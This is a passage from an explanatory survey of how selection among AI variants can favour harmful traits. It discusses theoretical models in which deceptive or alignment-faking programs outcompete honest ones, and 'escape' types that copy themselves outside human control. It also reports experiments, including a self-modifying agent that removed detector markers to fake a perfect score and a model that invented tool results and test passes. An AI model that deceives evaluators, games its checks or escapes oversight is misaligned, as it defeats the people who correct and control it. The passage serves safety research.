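If an audit removes each carrier with probability q before it is copied, the growth factor becomes 1.1 × (1 − q). The trait stops spreading when this factor is below 1, which happens when q exceeds 0.1/1.1, or 9.1%. An audit that catches 5% of carriers only slows the trait, which then takes about 209 generations to spread. That is 35 years at six releases a year, but three weeks at ten generations a day.

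The threshold is encouragingly low, because an audit can miss nine carriers in ten and still stop the trait from spreading. But this holds only if the audit runs in every generation, and an audit just above the threshold works slowly. If it catches 10% of carriers (q = 10%), a trait that half the population carries would take about 457 generations to fall to 1%. New carriers may also keep appearing. If the audit catches 20% of carriers and one clean variant in a thousand acquires the trait in each generation, carriers settle at just under 1% of the population instead of disappearing.

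The calculation assumes that a trait spreads only by copying, but agents that learn or search for improvements can change in other ways. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a companion paper by Lo and Zhao, compares selection among copies alone, selection among copies that pass on what they have learned, and selection among agents that also direct their own changes. According to the paper, if learning is fast enough relative to selection, agents that direct their own changes reach a demanding target in the fewest generations on average, and selection alone takes the most. So 96 generations is not a safe minimum. If agents can find a harmful but useful trick for themselves, it could become common much sooner, and removing the agents that use it would not stop others from finding it again.

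### Traits that hide from the audit

Some traits make their carriers harder to catch. Suppose the audit catches 20% of ordinary carriers. Their growth factor is then 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so they die out. But one carrier in a hundred also conceals the trait, and the audit catches only 4% of these. Their growth factor is 1.1 × 0.96 = 1.056, so they spread.

The audit seems to work for the first 30 generations, as ordinary carriers disappear and the total share of carriers falls from 1% to about 0.07%. The concealed carriers then spread, and the share returns to 1% at around generation 85 and reaches 99% at around generation 253.

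If the audit caught 50% of ordinary carriers instead of 20%, they would vanish sooner, but the concealed carriers would spread exactly as before. The 9.1% threshold therefore applies to the carriers that are hardest to catch, and a developer usually cannot measure the catch rate for those.

False alarms raise the threshold. If the audit also mistakenly removes 5% of clean variants, it must catch 13.6% of carriers to stop the trait from spreading, because those removals shrink the population that carriers compete with.

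### When AI systems design their successors

Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI that writes its own successor may produce something very different from itself. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) represents this with an infinite tree of programs. Each program designs successors with probabilities that depend only on its own code, and no program appears twice. People control a program's fitness, which is the amount of computing power they give to its successors, but not what it designs.

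Fitness need not rise under these conditions. If every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, there is nothing better to select and fitness can fall toward zero.

Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, roughly the average growth factor of all of a program's descendants over many generations. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. A's lineage is twice as large after one generation, so a test of the two programs today would favor A. But B's lineage is larger after three generations, at 2.25 to 2, and keeps growing.

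Harris proves that fitness does rise to its maximum under two further conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed probability of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and can produce only more locked copies. Locking prevents the population from losing a good design. Average fitness then approaches the highest value that any reachable program can have or approach, and nearly all of the population ends up close to it. Archives serve a similar purpose in today's systems, but a stored program does not keep receiving computing power as a locked lineage does.

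Harris then assumes that fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate the program, and that programs inherit the two parts independently. Under the same two conditions, both parts approach their maximum. For any capable and honest program, the process can also reach an equally capable program that deceives, and the deceptive one receives more computing power.

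A smaller reward for deception slows this process but doesn't change its outcome. If capability contributes 10 units of fitness and deception adds 0.1, deceptive programs have a 1% advantage. By the arithmetic of the first example, they would need about 924 generations to go from 1% to 99% of the population, instead of 96. A developer with a slow release cycle could reasonably ignore such an advantage, but one with a fast automated loop could not.

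The result depends heavily on the assumption that capability and deception are independent. Suppose instead that learning to deceive takes resources away from other abilities, so that an honest program can reach a capability of 10 and a deceptive one only 8. The deceptive program then wins if deception adds 3 units of fitness, for a total of 11, but loses if it adds 1.5. Harris also keeps the fitness function fixed, so evaluators never learn to recognize a trick. Programs in the model do not communicate, merge or respond to what people do. The theorem describes an eventual outcome but not how long it takes to reach.

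Harris suggests tying computing power to performance on well-defined tasks rather than to human judgment. This would remove the reward for fooling people, though Harris acknowledges that programs could still exploit the tasks. Two of the four coding systems that Pelleriti and colleagues studied did this by overfitting to public scores. A harder problem is that many qualities people want from a safe system, such as honesty about its own mistakes, have no objective test yet.

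Maximum fitness also does not guarantee a good outcome for people. Harris shows that if programs' average benefit to people is a continuous, bounded function of their fitness, the expected benefit converges to the average benefit of the fittest programs. This convergence is no longer assured if a single bad program can cause an unlimited loss, because even a tiny remaining share of such programs can outweigh all the others.

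### Better evaluators and changing tests

Harris leaves open whether evaluators could keep up by improving. Eicher (2026) simulates this in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each AI model in the simulation holds a set of beliefs. Each belief has an alignment signal, which measures how good it looks on a test, and a true value, which measures how much good or harm it does. A deceptive belief has a positive signal and a negative true value.

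In each generation, a test activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score is the average signal of those beliefs, weighted by how strongly the test activates them. Models with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and true value has no direct effect on which models do.

The most important setting is the correlation between signal and true value, which represents how good the evaluator is. At the start, a quarter of all beliefs are deceptive if there is no correlation, and about 10% are if the correlation is 0.8. In the simplest version, Eicher ran 50 simulations for each setting. With no correlation, deceptive beliefs rose to 35% of the final population's beliefs and the average true value was about zero. With perfect correlation, there were no deceptive beliefs and the average true value was 0.40. The average test score stayed between 0.39 and 0.43, so an evaluator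 who looked only at scores could not have told a good outcome from a bad one.

Mutation, which swaps some inherited beliefs for new ones, made this worse. Under strong selection, it raised the final test score from 0.70 to 0.96. But with mutation, stronger selection slightly lowered the true value, from −0.058 to −0.083.

Eicher also reports that deceptive beliefs made up 32% of the final population when only 10% of the starting beliefs came from a deceptive cluster. These figures don't show that the deceptive share tripled, because the final count includes every belief with a positive signal and a negative true value, and a neutral cluster centered close to zero probably contained many such beliefs from the start.

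The most elaborate version compares several ways of improving the evaluation with a baseline that has a fixed test and a fixed evaluator:

- Better evaluators, whose signal tracks true value more closely over time, cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points. The average score fell by 0.10. True value rose by 0.05, but this gain was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.
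- Adaptive tests, which replace weak questions with new ones aimed at, for example, common deceptive beliefs, did not significantly change the score and lowered true value by 0.06.
- The combination of better evaluators, adaptive tests and mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.12, with no significant change in the score.

Eicher concludes that the combination improved all three measures. This overstates the result, because the score did not improve. The combination was still the best option tested.

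The most surprising result is that adaptive tests alone fail. Eicher suggests that targeting common deceptive beliefs may temporarily disrupt the population. Another possible explanation is the scoring rule. When a new question activates a deceptive belief, the rule counts that belief's signal, which is positive, so a question designed to expose the belief may reward it instead. If so, sharper questions help only when the evaluator can also recognize a bad answer.

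Eicher did not test pairs of measures, such as better evaluators with mutation but without adaptive tests, so the simulation does not show which parts of the combination matter. The simulation also treats beliefs as independent and all evaluators as alike, and none of its models try to infer what the test is designed to detect. Its numbers have no real-world units, so the fall of 8.7 points can't be used to estimate how much a similar program would achieve at an AI company.

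### Penalties on copying

An evaluator who finds a bad system can also restrict its copying, for example by limiting its deployment or denying it computing power. Lo and Zhao work out when such a penalty favors real alignment. In their model, an aligned system provides a service to people, which slows its own growth, while a self-directed system puts everything into growth. Neither needs intentions, because the model tracks only which behavior spreads.

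If evaluators never make mistakes and systems cannot evade them, aligned systems outgrow self-directed ones whenever the penalty for being self-directed reduces growth more than alignment does. For example, a system that gives up 10% of its growth to help people will outgrow a self-directed competitor that loses 11% to the penalty.

Lo and Zhao then add errors and two ways of evading the penalty. There are now four types of system:

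- The self-directed type ignores the rules and receives the penalty unless evaluators misjudge it.
- The compliant type really is aligned, but evaluators sometimes penalize it by mistake.
- The display type is self-directed and pays a cost to look aligned, which always works.
- The escape type pays a cost to copy itself outside the channels that people control.

Let c be the cost of compliance, ε the error rate, and c_D and c_E the costs of display and escape. Lo and Zhao prove that the compliant type grows fastest only if the penalty π lies between

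π_L = c / (1 − 2ε + cε) and π_U = (min(c_D, c_E) − c) / (ε(1 − c)).

In their illustrative example, compliance reduces growth by 10%, display by 15% and escape by 20%, and evaluators make mistakes 10% of the time. The compliant type then grows fastest when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. The table gives growth relative to a self-directed system that receives no penalty.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Fastest |
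|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

A 90% penalty fails because evaluators wrongly apply it to 10% of compliant systems. This reduces the average growth of compliant systems by about 9%, on top of the 10% they lose by complying, and the two losses compound to about 18%. Display systems, which fake compliance, lose only 15% and are never penalized, so they overtake the compliant ones.

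Under these formulas, if the error rate rises from 10% to 20%, the range of penalties that work shrinks to between 16% and 28%. At 30%, no penalty works. If the error rate falls to 5%, the upper limit disappears and any penalty above about 11% works. Raising the cost of display from 15% to 20% also removes the upper limit. If faking has a lower cost than complying, no penalty can make the compliant type win. A developer with a weak evaluation therefore gains more from making it more accurate or harder to fool than from punishing failures more severely.

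The upper limit depends on the strong assumption that evaluators sometimes flag compliant systems but never flag display systems, which only fake compliance. If evaluators flagged both equally often, and faking lowered fitness more than complying did, compliance would beat display at any penalty, though escape could still set a limit. The assumption could hold, because a system selected for passing a test may look cleaner than one that is merely honest. Only evidence from real evaluations, not the model, could show whether it does.

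Alignment also has to last after the controls end. If people remove the penalty and support all AI systems equally, and alignment reduces growth by 5%, the ratio of aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its starting value within one human generation. This assumes 50 AI generations per human generation and only rare system failures. In other simulations, people still favored aligned systems to some extent after the controls ended, and the aligned share fell slowly. It stayed at 87% or more on average during the first human generation, but its long-run level was 20% to 48%. A government that relaxed its controls and saw little change over 25 years could wrongly conclude that alignment would last.

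Lo and Zhao also describe a way for alignment to survive without penalties. All copies of an AI system may depend on the same weights or infrastructure, so one failure can hit them all. If people prefer to restore systems that have helped them, some alignment acts as insurance and is worth the lost growth. Suppose such a failure happens in 2% of generations, alignment reduces growth by 10%, and people always restore the right systems. Selection then favors systems that behave in aligned ways 20% of the time. That share falls to zero once a system's ability to restore itself reaches about a fifth of what people can provide.

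*Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a companion paper by Brennan, Lo and Zhao, applies similar reasoning to systems that choose between completing a task and following rules of conduct. In that model, a lineage whose copies always put the task first dies out the first time its environment rewards good conduct instead. Occasional rewards for good conduct can therefore keep such conduct in the population, as long as breaking the rules at those moments is fatal to the lineage.

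### Laboratory loops and markets

None of the three models is fitted to data from real AI systems. Harris proves theorems, Eicher simulates invented beliefs, and Lo and Zhao choose illustrative parameter values. Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of parameter values from assumed ranges, and 2.4% met their condition for selection to favor enough alignment for people to survive. They warn that this figure is not a probability, partly because nobody has a record of the kind of failure their model requires.

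They do cite real behavior that resembles their display type. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that, under strong training pressure, reasoning models penalized for misbehavior visible in their written reasoning learned to hide it instead of stopping. This supports the mechanism but does not supply the costs or error rates that the formulas need. *Alignment by Socialization* cites a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system, and notes that this does not establish how the agents acquired the behavior. Experiments on self-modifying agents have measured losses of safety more directly, but the three models do not use those measurements.

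The models' assumptions also fit some settings better than others. Selection by a developer differs from selection by a market in ways that affect which calculations apply, though whether it is safer is a separate dispute.

| Assumption | Laboratory loop | Market |
|---|---|---|
| One party sets the selection rule (Harris) | Good fit | Poor fit, because many buyers and firms choose |
| Designs persist as exact copies (the spread calculation, Harris's locking) | Good fit where an archive keeps old versions | Partial fit, because developers retrain and replace models |
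| Evaluators can keep improving the tests (Eicher) | Good fit | Partial fit, through regulators and shared benchmarks |
| Someone can restrict the copying of any system (Lo and Zhao's penalty) | Good fit while the system stays contained | Poor fit without strong regulation |
| A system's earnings pay for more copies (Lo and Zhao) | Poor fit | Good fit |

The models fit imperfectly even when selection happens in a laboratory. Harris's model does not allow reuse of earlier designs, while AlphaEvolve puts older programs into the prompt as inspiration. Eicher describes the simulated selection as market and institutional pressure, because high-scoring models attract more users and so have more descendants, but the simulation's single, steadily improving evaluator looks more like a laboratory's safety team.

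Uneven auditing is a particular problem in a market. Suppose two firms each have half of all variants, and 1% of each firm's variants carry the harmful trait from the first example. The first firm's audit catches 20% of its carriers, and the second firm has no audit. The average catch rate of 10% is above the 9.1% threshold, but carriers at the second firm keep their full 10% advantage. If customers move freely between the firms, those carriers make up 99% of the market after about 104 generations. A single laboratory can avoid this by putting every variant through the same audit.

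## Evidence from digital organisms and bred animals

People have observed selection for decades in self-copying programs, in flasks of bacteria and on farms. In most of these cases, someone set the conditions hoping for a particular result, so the outcomes show how far people can steer evolution this way.

### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, an artificial world of self-copying programs on a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 machine instructions. Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that could only copy itself, and put it into the empty memory. Its descendants compete for processor time and memory, and random copying errors supply the variation. Once the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper deletes programs, starting mostly with the oldest and those that make the most errors. No test scores the programs, so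 all fitness in Tierra is emergent.

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Each program marks its parts with short labels, and a single flipped bit can turn the label for the copying routine into the label for the end of the program. A program with this error calculates its length as 45 instructions and copies only those, so its offspring has no copying routine. But Tierra lets programs read and run each other's code, so the offspring finds and uses a neighbor's copying routine. This parasite has less code to copy than its host, so reproducing takes less computation.

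Hosts then evolved resistance to the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite later overcame that resistance. Hyper-parasites captured the processor of any parasite that ran their code, and drove the parasites to extinction. Some later programs could copy themselves only next to similar neighbors, and 27-instruction cheaters invaded these cooperative groups. Nobody had planned these strategies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that Ray expected to spend perhaps years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing.

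Ray could favor small or large programs by changing how much processor time each size received, but he could not choose how programs became smaller, and one way was parasitism. The simulated computer enforced his strictest rule, that a program could write only to its own blocks of memory, and the rule held throughout. All the exploitation he describes used permissions he had left open, which let programs read and run each other's code.

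It isn't obvious that a designer should have removed the parasites. In one test without mutation, Ray started with 20 sizes of host program, and eight remained after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the test with a parasite added, 16 remained, including the parasite.

Ray used a simulated computer partly for safety. He worried that programs evolving in the machine code of real computers could become viruses that people would struggle to eradicate, because their code would keep changing. Inside the simulation, his programs were only data. This containment hindered him little, because he wanted only to study the programs. It would be a much greater drawback for the developer of an AI agent, since most of an agent's value comes from what it does outside its container.

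### Tests that reward the wrong thing

Most engineers who use digital evolution write a test to select variants, which gives them more control than Ray had. But selection favors whatever passes the test as written. Researchers call it specification gaming when a variant scores well on the test without serving its purpose.

Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts of this from researchers. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures built from blocks and scored each one by its average ground speed over a ten-second life. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like movement, but he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because falling gave them a high average speed. He fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

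A first fix does not always work. The researcher Krcah bred similar creatures to jump and scored each one by the greatest height its center of gravity reached. Some became tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. The new winners had a heavy head on top of a long pole. They toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air, and scored nearly ten times better without jumping.

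GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving patches, is closer to today's coding agents. In one experiment, it scored each candidate patch by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many candidates got perfect scores at once. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and because the scoring code gave full marks when it had nothing to compare, every other candidate got full marks too. Removing that candidate would not have fixed the scoring, because the files would still have been missing.

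In another experiment, a researcher tried to screen out organisms that had evolved to copy themselves faster, but the population evolved to behave differently during screening than in its normal environment.

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, so the collection shows that these failures occur in many kinds of system, but not how often. In most cases, the researchers eventually fixed the test. They could do so because they looked at the results and knew that a falling tower was not walking. Even experts gave up on one project, which searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The first winning arrangement put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model, got a result that broke a different physical law, and ended the collaboration.

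A different problem arises when a process can change its own settings. In one experiment, researchers let the mutation rate evolve, expecting better results. It evolved to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so a lineage that mutates less does better in the short run, but a population without mutation cannot improve. The problem disappeared when selection did not focus on short-term gains. This is a reason for caution about systems like Hyperagents that can revise their own rule for choosing parents, because they could damage their own search while every short-term measure looked fine.

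### Replaying evolution

Another way to measure control is to repeat the same evolutionary process. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the history of life would turn out differently each time it was replayed, and regretted that nobody could run the experiment. Researchers have since run small versions of it many times.

The simplest design changes only the random seed between runs. Taylor and Hallam (1998), in *Replaying the Tape*, ran an artificial evolutionary system 19 times this way, tracked each run with twelve measures, and compared every run with every other. Because only the seed differs, any real difference between the runs must come from chance.

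An experiment by Richard Lenski and colleagues shows how much chance can matter. They used Avida, a platform in which self-copying programs run faster, and so copy themselves faster, if they perform logical operations. The hardest operation, checking whether two numbers are equal, evolved in about half of the populations and took a different form each time, using between 17 and 43 instructions. Several of the successful lineages passed through mutations that made the program worse, and in two cases a mutation halved its fitness. A reviewer who checked each step for signs of progress could easily have rejected these lineages shortly before they evolved the equality check.

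A second design measures how much a population's history matters when its environment changes. Wagenaar and Adami, in *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, adapted populations of digital organisms to one environment and then moved copies of them to another. The populations adapted quickly, but their history still affected how well they did. History mattered more when the two environments were similar, and adaptation mattered more when they were different. In both cases the populations soon lost the ability to do computations that the new environment did not reward.

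That loss should worry anyone who selects for safe behavior in a laboratory and then releases the system into a market that doesn't reward it. But traits that reduce fitness do not always disappear. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms that had evolved to release a substance that helped their neighbors. When the researchers increased the fitness penalty for producing it, most populations quickly stopped, but some consistently continued across many repeats of the experiment. In those populations, the genes for the substance overlapped with genes needed for metabolism, so a mutation could rarely remove one without damaging the other. Safe behavior in an AI system might last longer if it depended on the same mechanisms as the system's useful abilities, but the experiment does not show how to arrange this in a neural network.

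*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) surveyed 51 replay studies covering 17 species. Populations with the same ancestor usually changed in broadly similar ways. Overall fitness was the most repeatable result, while the underlying traits and genes varied more.

An experiment that began in 1988 has followed 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* descended from a single clone. After more than 65,000 generations, all 12 grow faster than their ancestor and have larger cells. Useful mutations have often occurred in the same genes across populations, but the mutations themselves are rarely identical. Most of the populations do about equally well in the conditions they evolved in, but they differ considerably on other food sources. AI variants with equal scores on the selection criterion could likewise differ in settings the criterion doesn't cover, in which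 case equal scores would be poor evidence that the variants are equally safe there.

One population also acquired an ability that the other 11 still lack. The culture medium contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, one population started to grow on it, and its cell numbers increased several-fold. Researchers restarted this population thousands of times from samples frozen at 16 earlier points. The ability reappeared only in populations that started from generation 20,000 or later. So at least one mutation had made the ability possible by then, about 11,000 generations before it appeared.

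If a dangerous ability emerged in roughly one run out of twelve, five replays would miss it about 65% of the time, and a tester would need 35 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Each replay would have to be about as long as the original run. The number and length of replays matter because Ecoffet and colleagues propose similar experiments for studying the safety of open-ended AI.

The bacteria also provide a real example of a prediction of Harris's model, that the best variant today may not have the best descendants. In another of the 12 populations, the lineage that eventually took over was, at an early stage, less fit than one that later died out. Blount and colleagues report, based on replays from early samples, that the eventual winners took over because they were more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations.

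### Foxes, hens, bees and toads

Animal breeders have more control than any of these experimenters, because they choose every parent. Their best-known success is a silver fox experiment that the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started in the Soviet Union in 1959. Lyudmila Trut described it in a 1999 article. The breeders selected only for how a fox reacted when a person approached and tried to touch it. They let only the tamest breed, roughly one female in five and one male in twenty. Ecoffet and colleagues cite the experiment as having produced tameness in only 30 generations. The resulting foxes sought out people, whimpered for attention and licked their handlers.

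Some of the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails or patches of white fur, although nobody had selected for these traits. The founders came from fur farms, where earlier generations had already lived in captivity, so taming wild foxes would probably take longer than the experiment's 30 generations.

The fox breeders had an unusually good test, because the behavior they measured was very close to the behavior they wanted. Egg producers have a harder problem. When hens live in groups, a hen can lay more eggs than her cage mates partly by pecking them and keeping them away from food. Breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs can therefore favor aggression, and more hens die.

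William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, addressed this in the 1990s by changing the unit of selection. He housed hens from the same family together in a cage and kept or rejected each family as a group, so a hen that injured her cage mates reduced her own family's chance of breeding. Within a few generations, yearly deaths fell from about two thirds of the hens to under a tenth, and the average hen laid more eggs.

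Developers of AI agents that work in teams face a similar choice. If they copy whichever agent completes the most tasks, they may favor agents that use up shared computing time or interfere with others' work. Scoring and copying whole teams would remove this advantage, but it would also copy any harmful agent in an otherwise strong team.

The foxes and hens are examples of a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criterion and control copying. In an ecosystem scenario, organisms or AI systems copy themselves and selection arises without human control. Killer bees, which Ecoffet and colleagues mention as the result of an attempt to increase honey production, are an example. A geneticist brought African honeybees to Brazil in the 1950s, some escaped and bred with local bees, and their highly defensive descendants spread across much of the Americas. Australia's cane toads, which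 officials had released to eat beetles in sugar cane, also bred and spread on their own.

In both cases people had a sensible goal and chose animals they judged suitable for it. But once the animals were breeding freely, honey yield and appetite for beetles no longer decided which ones left descendants. A fox breeder who chose the wrong parents could choose differently the next year, but nobody could recall the bees. Two failures cannot show how often such releases go wrong, but they show why control over copying matters even when the first generation looks harmless.

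### What carries over to AI

Domestication has become a common analogy in the 2025 and 2026 dispute over whether laboratory selection is safer than market selection. AI differs from foxes and bacteria in several ways that affect how well the analogy applies.

One difference is generation time. The foxes took about 40 years to breed, but an automated loop that runs ten rounds a day completes 30 generations in three days. A developer could therefore select for a desirable trait very quickly, but would have far less time between generations to notice an undesirable one than the fox breeders, who had a year.

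Mutations are random, while a language model proposes edits based on what has worked in other programs, which could make program evolution more repeatable. Blount and colleagues find that closely related populations tend to evolve in similar ways, partly because they share genes and variation. Programs edited by the same language model also share a source of variation. Like the bacteria, the programs that Pelleriti and colleagues got from repeated prompts varied more in their details than in their scores.

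Directed variation also makes specification gaming easier. GenProg deleted the answer files only after a series of random changes, but a language model trained on a great deal of code that reads and deletes files might propose the same trick on its first attempt.

Animals' genes also do not pass on what the animals learn. If a fox learns to trust its keeper, its pups don't inherit that trust, so a breeder selects only on what the animals inherited. Self-modifying agents are language-model agents that change their own code, tools, memory or weights and keep the changes, so they can pass on anything they have learned. A bad habit that one agent learns on a single task can reach every later copy, and so can a useful safety lesson.

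The most important difference is intelligence, since no breeder has ever made an animal more intelligent than people. A fox cannot find out that its keepers are choosing which foxes will breed, or work out what they hope to see, so a keeper who sees a fox come up to be stroked has good reason to expect the same behavior tomorrow. Friendly behavior during a test is weaker evidence if the system being tested can recognize the test and understand what the testers want. The fox experiment shows that selection can make an animal friendly to people who understand it much better than it understands them, but no breeding experiment has tested selection on an animal that understands people better than they understand it.

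## Experiments on agents that modify themselves

Self-modifying agents can sometimes change the code that produces their scores. Since 2025, several groups have run experiments that select among such agents. Most of these experiments measure whether the agents become more capable, while a smaller and newer set measures whether they stay safe.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite would help. Nobody can produce such proofs for practical AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Each variant in their system is a coding agent. It consists of a language model, whose weights never change, and Python code that supplies the model's instructions and tools. The first agent had only two tools, one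 for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. A controller draws a parent from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that improvement to its own code, which produces a child.
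4. The controller tests the child on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

If an agent solves a share a of its tasks and has n working children, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that solves half of its tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05, while one that solves a fifth and has no children gets 0.047, so the controller is almost as likely to choose the weaker agent. Two agents in the best agent's lineage, from iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents.

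The team ran the loop for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source Python projects, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. The best openly available hand-built agent solved 51.0% of the same tasks. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the small subset that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some drop is normal when a search picks the best of many agents on a few dozen tasks, because the winner's score is partly luck.

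They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always chooses the highest-scoring parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so each working agent replaces the last | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Agents that modified themselves barely improved without an archive of many variants to branch from. With the archive but no self-improvement, the system still achieved about 60% of the full gain on both benchmarks. So the archive, the ordinary part of the method, contributed more than better agents becoming better at improving agents.

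These comparisons are too weak to measure the difference precisely. The versions ran for the same number of iterations, but a full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each run without the archive or without self-improvement cost about $10,000. The team reports repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

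The agents learned sensible engineering practices, such as replacing a single passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, making several attempts at a task and picking the best, and rejecting solutions that changed only the test files. The team's claim that these improvements generalize across models holds much better on SWE-bench than on Polyglot. When the team switched the agents to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, the evolved agent beat the first by little more than a percentage point with each of two Claude models.

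Other groups have since built on the design. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by scoring whole clades (an agent and all its descendants). This score is close to the lineage exponent in Harris's model.

### A perfect score without a cure

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do to the host computer. They set strict time limits, restricted network access and confined the changes to the agent's own Python code. A controller that the agents could not edit did all the copying, much as in a breeder scenario. They also monitored scores and code changes, and found no harmful or malicious behavior. This is somewhat reassuring, but they did not measure how safely the agents behaved before and after the changes.

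One of the team's side experiments shows how the process can go wrong. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes made up tool calls and their results when its input became very long. In one case, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none. The team ran the loop for 150 iterations to see whether it could evolve a fix.

The researchers used special markers to detect when a model imitated a tool call instead of making one. An agent's code wrote these markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool, so finding them in the model's own text meant that the model was imitating a call. An agent that never did this, and that used tools whenever it called the model, would earn the maximum score of 2.0.

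One agent scored 1.67 legitimately. Its lineage improved the logging and then tried several remedies, such as deleting invented results from the output. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. Its code stopped writing the markers that the detector looked for, although the instructions had said to leave them alone. The model could still invent results.

As with GenProg's deleted answer files, the score depended on records that the system under test could alter. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and report that this kind of gaming was more frequent when they did not. Hiding the detector was not enough because the agents could still rewrite the code that produced the markers. Generating the markers outside that code would have prevented this particular exploit.

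Three tasks and one run are too few to show how often such gaming occurs. The main experiments carried a similar risk, because the model that proposed improvements could see the benchmark's official tests. The team read logs and code changes and found no agent that had memorized answers.

### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a step written by people turns a failed task into an instruction for the next edit, and the agents cannot change that step. It suits programming because the skill needed to solve the tasks is also the one needed to improve the agent. It is less suited to other work, since getting better at judging research papers, for example, does not make an agent better at rewriting itself.

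Each hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including itself. In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues held fixed the language model, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents.

Results are medians from five runs of each version. On Polyglot, hyperagents gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had. In another test, agents predicted whether machine-learning conferences had accepted particular papers. On papers they had not seen, the best hyperagents were right about 71% of the time, while the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine scored zero. A version of it that people had adapted by hand for the task reached 59%, and the difference from hyperagents was not statistically significant. Making the self-improvement process editable therefore roughly replaced the human adaptation but did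 not clearly surpass it. The starting score of zero also exaggerates the improvement, because the first agent failed by giving answers in the wrong format, not because the model lacked any knowledge of papers.

Whether the system got better at making improvements matters more for safety. To test this, the team froze meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robot control and had them produce agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad math problems. After 50 iterations, the best resulting agents graded 63% of solutions correctly, while agents produced by the original meta agent stayed at zero. Transferring only the evolved meta agent worked almost as well as transferring the whole program, and transferring only the task agent helped little.

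So part of what evolved was a general skill at making improvements. The evolved meta agents recorded which versions had done well and why, and consulted these records before the next edit. But the advantage was mostly a head start. When the whole system could keep modifying itself for 200 iterations, runs that began with evolved hyperagents reached 64% and runs that began from scratch reached 61%, a difference that was not significant. The researchers say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

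Their safety section describes precautions and concerns but includes no measurements. Agent-written code ran in containers with a restricted workspace, limits on time and memory, and no general access to outside networks. The agents never saw the final test tasks, though the researchers acknowledge that this does not stop agents from gaming the training score. They also warn that such systems may eventually change faster than people can audit them, and that the current safeguards could become infeasible as capability grows.

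### Measuring safety before and after

The experiments so far were designed to raise capability. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) instead tested the safety of existing self-modifying agents before and after the agents changed themselves. They use the term "misevolution" for a loss of safety that comes from an agent's own changes, with no attacker involved. They looked for it in the agents' weights, memory, tools and workflow.

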